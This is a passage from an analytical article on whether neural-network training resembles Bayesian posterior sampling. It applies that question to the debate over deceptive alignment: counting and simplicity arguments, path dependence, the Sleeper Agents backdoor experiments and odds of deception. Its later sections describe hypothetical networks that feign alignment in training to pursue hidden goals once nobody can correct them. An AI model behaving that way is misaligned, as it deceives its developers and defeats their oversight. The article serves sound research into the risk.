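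They concluded that curation, augmentation and bad priors can each produce the effect alone, so it probably has no single cause and no simple fix. Izmailov and colleagues give the prior a smaller role, since their HMC averages at T = 1 beat SGD on clean test data for every prior variance they tried. The question is still open. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats the effect as a challenge to both priors and inference methods, and cites work in which it depended on the architecture.

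### Underfitting

These causes have something in common. In each case the exact posterior gives too much weight to networks that fit the training data loosely. Let λ = 1/T be the power applied to the likelihood. As λ rises, the average test loss of networks drawn from the posterior changes at the rate

−n × Cov(training loss, test loss)

where n is the number of training examples, both losses are averages per example, and the covariance is taken across the networks in the posterior. Cooling helps the typical network when the networks with lower training loss also have lower test loss. It hurts when fitting the training data better comes with doing worse on new data. The training loss itself always falls, because its covariance with itself is its variance.

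*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), which includes the paper *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, builds on this idea. It argues that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold-posterior effect only if the exact posterior underfits, meaning that some other distribution over the weights would do better on both the training data and new data. This also explains why cooling can help more with data augmentation. If altered copies of the pictures carry extra information about new pictures, the loss on them follows the test loss more closely.

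The formula describes individual networks, but the experiments scored their averaged predictions. Cooling makes the sampled networks more alike, so averaging them helps less, and the averaged prediction can get worse even if each network improves. This tradeoff also explains why a cold posterior doesn't always help when the model is wrong. Statisticians studying misspecified models had found cases where *warm* posteriors, with T above 1, predict better.

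### Does the temperature matter with more data?

In simple models, cooling the posterior hardly changes its predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and the prior is uniform over the coin's bias. The exact posterior gives the next toss a 66.7% chance of heads, and tempering the likelihood to T = 0.1 raises that to 69.6%. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both give about 70.0%. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, that the temperature affects predictions in small samples but makes practically no difference in moderate or large ones.

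The proof requires the posterior to concentrate around the best parameter values as data accumulate. A network with hundreds of weights per example is far from meeting that condition. The 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 are a small sample for most image classifiers, and temperature clearly mattered on that dataset. The theorem is best read as a reason to look for the effect where there are few examples per weight.

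Reinforcement learning is such a case, because an agent starts with no data and collects it by acting. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward each action will bring and uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore. It tested five temperatures with 50 runs each on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and found that colder posteriors performed better. This is awkward for the method, because cooling understates the uncertainty that is supposed to guide exploration. The paper treats misspecification as the problem and better priors as part of the remedy. Augmentation and labellers who agree too readily can't explain the effect in every such case.

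Theorists have moved to models simple enough for exact calculation, such as the linear networks in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026).

### Which temperature resembles training?

These experiments all compare one posterior with another, or with the accuracy of a trained network. They can help tell us whether SGD samples the exact posterior only if we also know which temperature training resembles. Some evidence suggests that it resembles a cold one. Wenzel and colleagues' algorithm becomes ordinary SGD with momentum if we set T to zero and drop the two refinements. On digits with added noise, cooling HMC to T = 0.001 closed the gap with SGD that Izmailov and colleagues had found at T = 1.

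In another experiment, Wenzel and colleagues trained the image classifier with SGD, switched to posterior sampling for 500 epochs, and then switched back to SGD. The network's accuracy returned to that of ordinary training, so SGD did not preserve the posterior. SGD also did not preserve it when Peleg and Hein started from random networks that fitted the data.

But these results concern how closely a network fits the data once training has settled, not which function it settles on. In the example with A and B, a posterior at T = 0.1 puts practically all its probability on B. SGD reaches B only if it starts in the region from which training leads there, and the region leading to A may well be far larger. If 80% of runs ended at A, a temperature of about 0.6 would match that split, which is much closer to the exact posterior (T = 1) than the near-zero temperature that the training losses inside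 each region might suggest.

Weights that the data don't constrain cause a similar mismatch. Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.001 shrinks their spread to about 3% of the prior's, which probably explains part of the match on noisy digits. But for these weights, SGD without weight decay corresponds to T = 1 if its starting weights follow the prior.

The dispute mostly doesn't affect the counting experiments. Their likelihood is all-or-nothing, so raising it to any power changes nothing, and tempering it can't produce a cold-posterior effect. Cooling the prior as well would only shrink the weights, which doesn't change any labels in a ReLU network without bias terms. For the digits, Mingard and colleagues' squared-error posterior has a noise variance of 0.002. This is the same as a variance of 1 with the likelihood tempered to T = 0.002, so the posterior that SGD matched could also be called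 very cold. For squared error, a temperature means little unless the noise level at T = 1 is specified.

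## Where do arguments about deceptive networks assume Bayesian selection?

Several writers on AI safety have used the counting experiments to predict the results of training networks far more capable than a digit classifier. They are concerned about deceptive alignment, a term introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A deceptively aligned network has a different goal from the one its developers intended, but behaves well in training because that helps it reach its own goal later, when nobody can easily correct it. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (Xu, 2020) compares it to a student at an etiquette school who cares only about eating sweets and behaves perfectly to graduate and get back to them.

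An honest network and a deceptive one can give identical answers throughout training, so they have the same loss, and which one training finds must depend on something else. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses a simpler example from Ajeya Cotra. A classifier learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same forms with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by form both fit the training data perfectly, yet trained networks consistently sort by colour. Researchers call such a preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well an inductive bias. If training samples the Bayesian posterior, this bias is the prior over functions.

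### The counting argument

Xu considers networks that are capable enough to plan and that reach zero loss by pursuing the base objective, the goal that training rewards. Internally aligned networks have the base objective as their final goal. Corrigibly aligned networks pursue whatever their picture of the world identifies as the base objective. Deceptively aligned networks pursue the base objective only as a means to another goal. Xu and Hubinger both illustrate the three types with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's aims, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to require, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to go to heaven.

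Only one goal is exactly the base objective, and few pointers pick it out reliably, but almost any long-term goal could give a network a reason to behave well in training. The argument then has three steps:

1. Among the networks that pursue the base objective, far more do so as a means than as an end.
2. A randomly chosen network that pursues the base objective is therefore probably deceptive.
3. SGD will therefore probably produce a deceptive network, unless it systematically favours one of the other groups.

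Getting from step 2 to step 3 requires a claim about how training samples. "Randomly chosen" has no definite meaning without a distribution. We could pick uniformly from a list of all the functions that fit the training data, draw random weights and keep the networks that fit, or train many networks from random starts. The first two methods give very different distributions, but the last two give nearly the same one if the Bayesian sampling hypothesis holds. The hypothesis would therefore justify using a prior-weighted count of functions to predict the results of training, but not an unweighted count.

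Xu treats deception as the default, so anyone who doubts it has to show that SGD favours alignment. But he concedes in a footnote that SGD probably has some bias, and a process with an unknown bias need not favour the more numerous kind of network. Besides counting networks, he also argues that the individual steps of gradient descent favour deception.

### If the prior decides

Hubinger considers two ways training might work and argues that both lead to deception. With low path dependence, similar training runs end at essentially the same solution, and static properties such as simplicity determine which one. With high path dependence, the outcome depends on the order in which the network acquires its traits.

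For the first case, he imagines a network made of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. All three groups need the same world model and planning procedure, so he compares only how much information it takes to specify the goal. An internally aligned network has to store the whole base objective in its weights, and a corrigible one has to store a reliable way of identifying it. A deceptive network needs to store only some long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and can work out while it runs what training rewards. Its advantage grows as the base objective gets more complicated.

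Xu reasons similarly but reaches a different ranking. He assumes that every network's world model already contains a copy of the base objective. A corrigible network adds a pointer to that copy, an internally aligned one adds a second copy, and a deceptive one adds whatever goal it picked up earlier in training. That goal probably resembles the base objective and is therefore longer than a pointer, so simplicity slightly favours the corrigible network. Xu agrees that the simplest network would be deceptive, with a very short goal, but he sees no route by which SGD would reach it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training follows the Bayesian posterior. If it does, the route doesn't matter and Hubinger's comparison applies, but if SGD can reach only some solutions, it may never reach the shortest possible goal.

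Hubinger does argue that a bias towards fast networks would favour honest ones, because a deceptive network needs extra computation to work out that good behaviour serves its goal. But he doubts that developers would accept this bias, because among translation models of different sizes, the smallest that fitted the training data had the worst test loss.

He cites Mingard and colleagues as evidence for low path dependence, which he considers slightly more likely than high. He takes their match between training and random sampling to mean that the inductive bias comes mostly from the distribution of starting weights and the parameter-function map, and little from the details of gradient descent. The experiments support this less directly than he suggests. Even on the digits, different runs ended at different functions, so following the posterior doesn't mean always reaching the same solution.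 An honest and a deceptive network would also agree on test pictures that resemble the training pictures, so the experiments would have counted them as one function. The Oxford group measured the simplicity of a network's outputs, which doesn't show that networks with shorter goals fill more of the weight space.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, use the premise more cautiously and remain mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. They write that if SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler, developers may be able to approximate a prior of their choice, such as one that penalises long computations. Their wording resembles the title of Mingard and colleagues' paper. Hubinger expects deception to take extra computation, so the premise behind his simplicity argument could also support a defence against deception.

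### If the order of learning decides

For high path dependence, Hubinger asks how many changes gradient descent has to make to reach each group, and how much each change improves performance. The network first pursues rough proxies, such as moving right in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge. To become internally aligned, it needs near-perfect proxies before it learns that it is in training. That order is unlikely because improving a proxy has diminishing returns. Xu notes that once a proxy agrees with the base objective in 99% of cases, further improvement brings 99% less benefit. A corrigible network has the same problem with its pointer to the base objective, much as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a human.

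Gradient descent only has to extend the network's existing proxies into long-term goals to make it deceptive. The network then has a reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards, so its performance improves at once. After that, every long-term goal gives the same performance, so no gradient corrects the goal.

The prior plays no part in this argument. Exact posterior sampling would undermine it, because the share of runs ending at each function would then not depend on the path training took. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, that performed equally well on that data but sometimes generalised very differently. He also cites reinforcement learning, where agents trained with identical set-ups sometimes learn the task and sometimes fail.

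Runs that sample exactly from a Bayesian posterior can still differ, so variation between runs isn't evidence against Bayesian sampling. If the posterior gives one function 70% probability and another 30%, two such runs will end at different functions 42% of the time. Hebbar and Hubinger group eight properties under path dependence, including variation between runs, the survival of early circuits, and the lack of any formula that predicts the result without following training step by step. They say they have no proof that these properties go together. Under posterior sampling, two of them don't, because runs can vary widely even though such a formula exists.

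A better test gives the same further training to networks with different histories. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, which Hubinger cited in 2024, researchers planted hidden bad behaviour in language models and then put them through safety training. The behaviour faded in small models but survived in large ones. If training sampled the posterior, the starting point would eventually stop affecting the result, so the experiments suggest that it still mattered in large models. Critics pointed out that they don't show that ordinary training would produce such behaviour.

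Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also argues from what a network has to learn, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He starts from four "foundational properties" that deceptive alignment requires, beginning with goal-directed behaviour. A commenter on Xu's post makes the related argument that a deceptive network needs a long-term goal and awareness of its situation by about the time it understands the base objective. But caring about the distant future doesn't improve a network's training performance unless it is already deceptive, so gradient descent does not select for such a goal. Hubinger's account avoids this problem only if the network already understands the training process when its goals become long-term.

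Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates arguments about the path SGD takes from arguments about the simplicity and speed of the finished network. It also discusses whether simplicity and speed could affect the path. If they do, the two kinds of argument are harder to separate, because a simple goal could be both common among random networks and easy for gradient descent to reach.

### Does the count need weights?

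Carlsmith also gives two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward, so we should expect SGD to select a schemer, other things being equal. In the "hazy" version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the reasoning in both versions would also predict that networks almost always overfit, because far more functions fit a training set and fail on new inputs than fit it and succeed. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the 992 examples has about 430 million digits. A typical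 one gets only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, yet trained networks generalise to new problems.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes, since dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a 50% chance. They also doubt that goals are the right things to count, because they see a goal as just a compact description of behaviour. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

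Their addition example refutes a uniform count over functions, but not a count weighted by the prior. Hubinger made this defence in the discussion below the essay. He argued that the overfitting argument counts a general rule only once, although a huge number of parameter settings implement it. There are so many because a short program leaves most of the memory free to hold anything, while a program that stores every example separately uses much more of it. He maintained that the arguments he favoured had always been about parameter settings rather than functions.

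His critics replied that his talk had allowed essentially one way to be internally aligned, which makes little sense if he was counting parameter settings, and that nobody knew enough about those settings to count them. The second point is more serious. Weighting by the prior deals with the overfitting objection, because random weights favour functions that generalise. But the argument then depends on training following that prior, and on an estimate of how much prior probability deceptive networks have, which the number of possible goals doesn't provide. Belrose thought that a count weighted by the distribution of starting weights is no longer a counting argument.

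Simplicity doesn't provide the missing estimate either. Belrose and Pope point out that if "simple" just means "probable", calling a function simple is no evidence that it is probable. Carlsmith also warns against using the word this way. Belrose and Pope add that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This counts against deception only if training has the same bias.

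When the discussion resumed in late 2025, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are equivalent, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value. Another participant cited an agent that had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted those episodes. Byrnes considered such agents uninformative because they are too simple to scheme. If a network can scheme, he argued, every goal is compatible with the training data, since good behaviour serves all of them. The data then can't rule out bad goals in the way they rule out wrong functions, so the result depends entirely on the inductive bias.

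*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explicitly states the general argument's premise that we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys. It concludes that we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Experiments comparing SGD with the Bayesian posterior bear directly on this condition, because evidence about how SGD samples networks could supply such a reason.

### Which arguments need which premise

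The unweighted counting argument works only if training is equally likely to find any function that fits the training data, and the counting experiments contradict this. The other arguments differ in how closely training must follow the Bayesian posterior for them to work.

| Argument | Conclusion | What it needs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Count weighted by the prior (Hubinger's defence) | Deception is likely | Follow the posterior, since the size of the difference is unknown |
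| Training designed to approximate a chosen prior (Hebbar and Hubinger) | Developers may be able to disfavour deception | Follow the posterior |
| Simplicity, for a very complicated base objective (Hubinger) | Deception is likely | A rough correlation, if the difference in prior is large |
| Bias towards outputs that change gradually (Belrose and Pope) | Deception is unlikely | A rough correlation |
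| Order of learning (Xu, Hubinger) | Deception is likely | Neither |
| Properties a deceptive network must acquire (Wheaton) | Deception is unlikely | Neither |
| Objection to the principle of indifference (Belrose and Pope) | The count is no evidence | Neither |
| Hazy count (Carlsmith) | Deception deserves substantial weight | Neither, but it gives no specific probability |

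## How far could the measured gaps change the odds of a deceptive network?

Training matches the posterior only roughly, but an argument from the prior can still hold if the prior is lopsided enough. The larger the gaps, the more lopsided the prior needs to be.

### Correcting the odds

Let H be an honest network and D a deceptive one, both of which fit the training data. For each, let k be the factor by which training produces it more or less often than the posterior predicts:

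k_D = P_SGD(D|S) / P_B(D|S) and k_H = P_SGD(H|S) / P_B(H|S)

Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives the correction:

odds under training = posterior odds × (k_D / k_H)

Here the odds are the probability of D divided by the probability of H. Suppose the posterior makes D a thousand times less likely than H, but training produces D three times as often as the posterior predicts and H half as often as it predicts. The odds then rise from 1 to 1,000 to 6 to 1,000. A bias that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the odds. D and H can also stand for groups of functions, because a group's k is the average of its members' k's, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

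In the counting experiments, the common functions mostly had training and posterior probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. If this also held for D and H, the worst case would be k_D = 10 and k_H = 0.1, or the reverse, so the odds of deception under training would be within a factor of 100 of the posterior odds. If the posterior odds were 1:1, the probability of deception could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and we would learn almost nothing from the prior. Posterior odds of 10⁻¹⁰ would become at most 10⁻⁸, and posterior odds of 10¹⁰ would remain at least 10⁸.

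Hubinger compares honest and deceptive networks by how much information it takes to specify their goals. If each extra bit halves a network's prior probability, a factor of 100 equals about 6.6 bits. A gap of that size could reverse his comparison only if the two descriptions differ by less than seven bits, roughly the information in one typed character.

Even the 100-fold limit is generous, because the average of k over all functions, weighted by posterior probability, must be 1. If D and H each have 50% of the posterior and nothing else fits the data, k_H = 0.1 means k_D is 1.9, which gives a 95% chance of deception instead of 99%. If H has nearly all the posterior probability, k_H can't be far below 1 unless training often finds other functions.

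The formula also separates the two claims that Xu makes in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* His count of networks implies that the posterior odds are above 1, provided that "random" means drawn from the prior. His claim that SGD systematically favours deception means that k_D/k_H is above 1. If the posterior odds are actually ten orders of magnitude below 1, a bias of the size measured so far is too small to support his conclusion.

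### A gap in the exponent

The 100-fold limit assumes that the gaps don't grow as functions become rarer, but they could grow if small biases accumulate. Suppose a deceptive network needs ten features that an honest one doesn't, and each appears in one in ten random networks. The posterior odds are then 10⁻¹⁰. If training finds each feature 3.2 times as often as random sampling does, the odds rise about 100,000-fold, to 10⁻⁵.

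We can write a gap of this kind as an exponent:

P_SGD ∝ P_B^a

The odds under training are then the posterior odds raised to the power a. The distribution is flatter than the posterior if a is below 1 and sharper if a is above 1. The table compares the two kinds of gap.

| Posterior odds, D to H | Each k within tenfold | a = 0.8 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ to 1 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
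| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² | 0.0006 | 10⁻² |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰² to 10⁻⁹⁸ | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ |

An exponent can change the odds by far more than a factor of 100, but it never changes which of two functions is more likely. For example, with a = 0.5, odds of 10⁻¹⁰ become 10⁻⁵, and H is still far more likely.

This is less reassuring for groups of functions, because the number of functions in a group matters more the further a falls below 1. Suppose H is a single function with 99% of the posterior, and the deceptive group contains a million functions with a posterior probability of 10⁻⁸ each, or 1% in total. With a = 0.8, training would end at one of the deceptive functions about 29% of the time. With a = 0.5, it would do so 99% of the time, although H would still be more likely than any one of them. At a = 0, every function that fits is equally likely, which is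 the assumption behind the unweighted counting argument.

The counting experiments don't determine a very precisely. They cover about five orders of magnitude, and with a = 0.8, k would change by only a factor of ten over that range. Agreement within a factor of ten therefore can't rule out a = 0.8 or a = 1.2.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose suggest one reason for an exponent below 1. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step, which brings training closer to moving through function space, so simple functions would lose some of the advantage they have in weight space. They offer this as a possible explanation for why adaptive methods often generalise worse. The digit counts don't clearly support it, because RMSprop is also adaptive and its mean error was less than half of Adam's.

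The exponent a is different from the temperature in theories that describe SGD as sampling a tempered posterior. Raising the likelihood to a power affects two networks with the same loss equally, so a uniform temperature on the likelihood doesn't change their odds. The tempered-posterior result also depends on assumptions that can fail. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists them: small steps, batches far smaller than the dataset, gradient noise that changes slowly from place to place, and noise that doesn't vanish in any direction. The last assumption fails in Corlouer's examples, where SGD got stuck because the noise disappeared.

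Hennick and De Baerdemacker allow the temperature to vary from region to region. In their theory, it depends on the ratio between the local learning coefficient λ and a "spectral dimension", which describes how quickly SGD spreads through the region it can reach. They estimate this ratio at about 1.0 for TinyStories-33M, 1.6 for a language model with 15 million weights, and 126 for an image classifier. So even if the theory is right, a correction measured on one model can't be applied to another.

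### Rare outcomes

A gap that barely changes the probability of the most common functions can multiply the probability of a rare one. In the main digit experiment, functions that only one method found accounted for 2.30% of the training probability and 0.04% of the posterior probability, a ratio of about 57. With 20% of the labels randomised, they accounted for 75.7% and at most 0.7%, a ratio of at least about 108. Mingard and colleagues published the shares but not the ratios, which are calculated here.

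The odds formula also uses the k of the shared set, which is 0.98 for the clean digits and 0.24 for the noisy ones. The odds of ending outside the shared set are therefore about 59 times higher under training than under the posterior for clean digits, and about 440 times higher for noisy ones. The increase for noisy digits is above the 100-fold limit. Ending outside the shared set is unlikely under the posterior for these digits, but it is the usual result of training. This looks like the example of the million deceptive functions, where training gave many individually improbable functions more probability than the posterior did.

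If an outcome has a probability of 0.04%, a developer who trains ten models has a 0.4% chance of getting it at least once. At 2.30%, the chance is 21%.

These ratios are rough because the same samples were used to decide which functions counted as shared and to measure the gaps. If training found a function that posterior sampling missed, that function is left out of the set and its observed posterior share is zero, even though its true probability isn't. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a ratio of 57 with a million samples of each kind, but the ratio's exact size is uncertain. If the two noisy-label samples differed in size, that could account for part of the ratio of 108. Using one pair of samples to define the set and a second pair to measure it would give a cleaner estimate. Some of the gap may also come from approximating the network's posterior with that of an infinitely wide network.

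Even a reliable ratio for the whole group wouldn't apply to each function in it. Training may have produced some of those in the 2.30% at close to their posterior rates. These functions are also unusual only in the digits they mislabel.

Counting how often functions appear across training runs can't measure much rarer outcomes. Even with a k of 10,000, a function with a posterior probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would have a 37% chance of never appearing in a million runs. The tenfold figure is therefore an extrapolation for functions this rare, and one result suggests that it may be optimistic. When Mingard and colleagues raised Adam's learning rate to compensate for larger batches, the common functions returned to similar frequencies, but the rare ones matched less well. The same correction may not work for functions too rare to count.

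### When two networks count as one function

The bigger problem is that the experiments would count an honest and a deceptive network as one function, since the two would give the same labels on 50 to 100 ordinary test inputs. The counts therefore measure only their combined k:

[P_SGD(D) + P_SGD(H)] / [P_B(D) + P_B(H)]

Suppose this one function has a 40% probability under both the posterior and training. The posterior gives 39.96% to H and 0.04% to D, while training gives 20% to each. The combined k is exactly 1, even though k_D is 500 and the odds of deception rise from about 1 in 1,000 to even. So the measured agreement puts no limit on k_D/k_H.

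The same thing would happen with the coloured shapes in Cotra's example. Testing on a hundred more shapes of the kind used in training would never distinguish a network that sorts by colour from one that sorts by form, but testing on a single shape with its colour swapped would. Mingard and colleagues' definition allows unusual test inputs, so experimenters could add swapped shapes and count again. Doing the same for deception is much harder, because it would require inputs on which a deceptive network acts on its own goal, and nobody has a list of those.

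Mingard and colleagues designed their comparison to study why networks with more weights than data generalise at all, which they treat as a separate question from how tuning improves networks that already generalise. Neither question covers the choice between D and H, since both networks would do equally well on ordinary inputs.

A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* doubts that anyone has conclusive evidence of low path dependence for any existing training process, because that would require showing that two models are basically equivalent on basically all inputs. Agreement on 100 test pictures covers only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

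### The same training, a hundred times over

The closest existing evidence comes from experiments that train a network repeatedly and then test it on inputs unlike its training data. The best known, which Hubinger cites as a sign of path dependence, is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. In it, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

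On new examples of the usual kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label on 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a test set designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The next table gives the share of correct answers on three kinds of sentence where the shortcut fails.

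| Sentence type | Worst copy | Best copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Practically every copy failed on passives, so training consistently produced this behaviour even though the ordinary test examples didn't reveal it. On the other two, the outcome varied from run to run. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that handled such sentences fairly well and the copies that didn't lie in separate basins of the loss. The posterior and training could most easily differ in which basin they favour, because the posterior depends on each basin's volume, while training depends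 on its catchment, the set of starting points from which training reaches it.

How much of this is real variation depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. It separated the differences between runs that come from the particular test sentences from those that would remain on an unlimited test set. The remaining differences had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, which is about 100 times the variance. For the smaller model, choosing the runs with the best validation scores hardly improved test scores.

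More training can make diverging runs agree again. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting weights and other random choices. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and small ones never did. Even where runs came to agree on average, they agreed less reliably on rare words and content words than on common words and grammatical ones.

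More recently, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser with a two-billion-weight language model, starting every run from identical weights. The seed therefore affected only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Across six seeds, the share of words transcribed wrongly varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source and by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. The best seed on the training source was the worst on the other collection.

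Harder recordings explain part of this increase. The spread was 1.1% of the average error on easy familiar recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones from the same source and 18.6% on the new collection. The main measure was how unequally the system served different ethnic groups, and 78% of its spread remained with dropout turned off. That points to data order, but Ginjala and colleagues don't name it as the only remaining cause because they didn't force the hardware to repeat its calculations exactly. Training on about twice as much data, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

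### Why the spread doesn't refute Bayesian sampling

None of these experiments calculated a posterior, and a posterior can be just as spread out as the trained networks. If the training sentences contain little information about swapped subjects and objects, the posterior keeps most of the prior's uncertainty about them. Random samples from it could then include some networks that get 0% of the swaps right and others that get 66%. Individual HMC samples disagreed about some pictures in much the same way.

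McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to many minima that are "equally attractive" to the model, which makes the choice among them essentially arbitrary. That description would fit a posterior with many basins of similar volume equally well. The consistent results on passives aren't evidence for Bayesian sampling either, because an optimiser bias that affects every run alike would also produce them.

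Fine-tuning adds a further difficulty, because it isn't clear which prior to use. Nearly all of the weights in the BERT copies started at the same fixed values instead of being drawn from a distribution, and in the speech experiment all of them did. Researchers would have to specify a prior around the pretrained weights before they could say whether the runs match its posterior.

Hebbar and Hubinger list "variance across runs" and "sensitivity to small changes in the training setup" as separate properties, and only the second can contradict Bayesian sampling. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or the order of the examples, so an experimenter could train many networks from random starts with one batch size, train as many again with another, and compare how often each function appears. If the frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, at most one of the batch sizes samples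 from the posterior.

A test of data order would have to use one fixed order of examples for every run in the first group and another for every run in the second. Reshuffling for every run would give both groups the same mixture of orders and hide the effect. If half the runs in one group and 70% in the other handled swapped sentences, about 93 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

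On ordinary digits, Mingard and colleagues found that the distribution changes with the batch size and the optimiser. There is less evidence for inputs outside the training distribution. Ginjala and colleagues found that the spread in their main measure rose by a factor of 1.20 when they trained for three epochs instead of one, but they compared only four seeds. They also estimate that detecting a moderate difference in one of their accent measures would take 94 seeds per setting, which they call "more than anyone will train". For large models, the cost of repeated training is likely to be the main obstacle to this test.

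### Too small to matter, or measured in the wrong place?

In a comment on *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, a post by a participant in the Oxford group's research, a reviewer calls any bias that SGD adds to the prior "a relatively weak effect". On this view, the gaps are too small to make a network likely if the prior disfavours it. Raising a deceptive network from posterior odds of 10⁻¹⁰ to a 1% chance would take a k_D/k_H of about 10⁸, but the largest ratio in the counts is about 440. SGD also matched the Bayesian posterior more closely when Mingard and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 digits, and today's models train on far more data than that.

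The size of the exponents for larger networks strengthens this case. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a volume for Pythia 31M with an exponent of about 360 million. If the exponents for an honest and a deceptive network of that size differed by just one part in a million, the two probabilities would differ by 360 orders of magnitude. A correction of a few orders of magnitude would then almost never matter, because nearly even odds would be a coincidence. In the poisoning experiment, the network trained to fail had the smaller volume.

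The opposing case is that the gaps are largest where a deceptive network would differ from an honest one. Training departed furthest from the posterior on rare functions and with noisy labels. HMC samples and networks trained with weight decay performed similarly on clean pictures but very differently on corrupted ones. An honest and a deceptive network differ only on inputs where the training data don't determine the output, and agreement within a factor of ten on ordinary digits doesn't show how closely training matches the posterior on those inputs. The argument from scale is also weaker if the two networks have the same knowledge and ability to plan and differ only in a goal that takes a few dozen bits to specify, because their prior probabilities could then be close enough for the measured gaps to matter. Some of the BERT copies learned to handle swapped sentences fairly well and others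 didn't learn to at all, which shows that training can leave how a network generalises nearly undetermined.

The second case is the stronger criticism, because the tenfold figure was never a measurement of k_D/k_H. It is a weaker warning about deception, because large gaps could either raise or lower the odds of a deceptive network. A flattened distribution raises the odds of whichever kind of network the prior disfavours. If Hubinger is right that a deceptive network has the simpler goal, flattening would raise the odds of an honest one.
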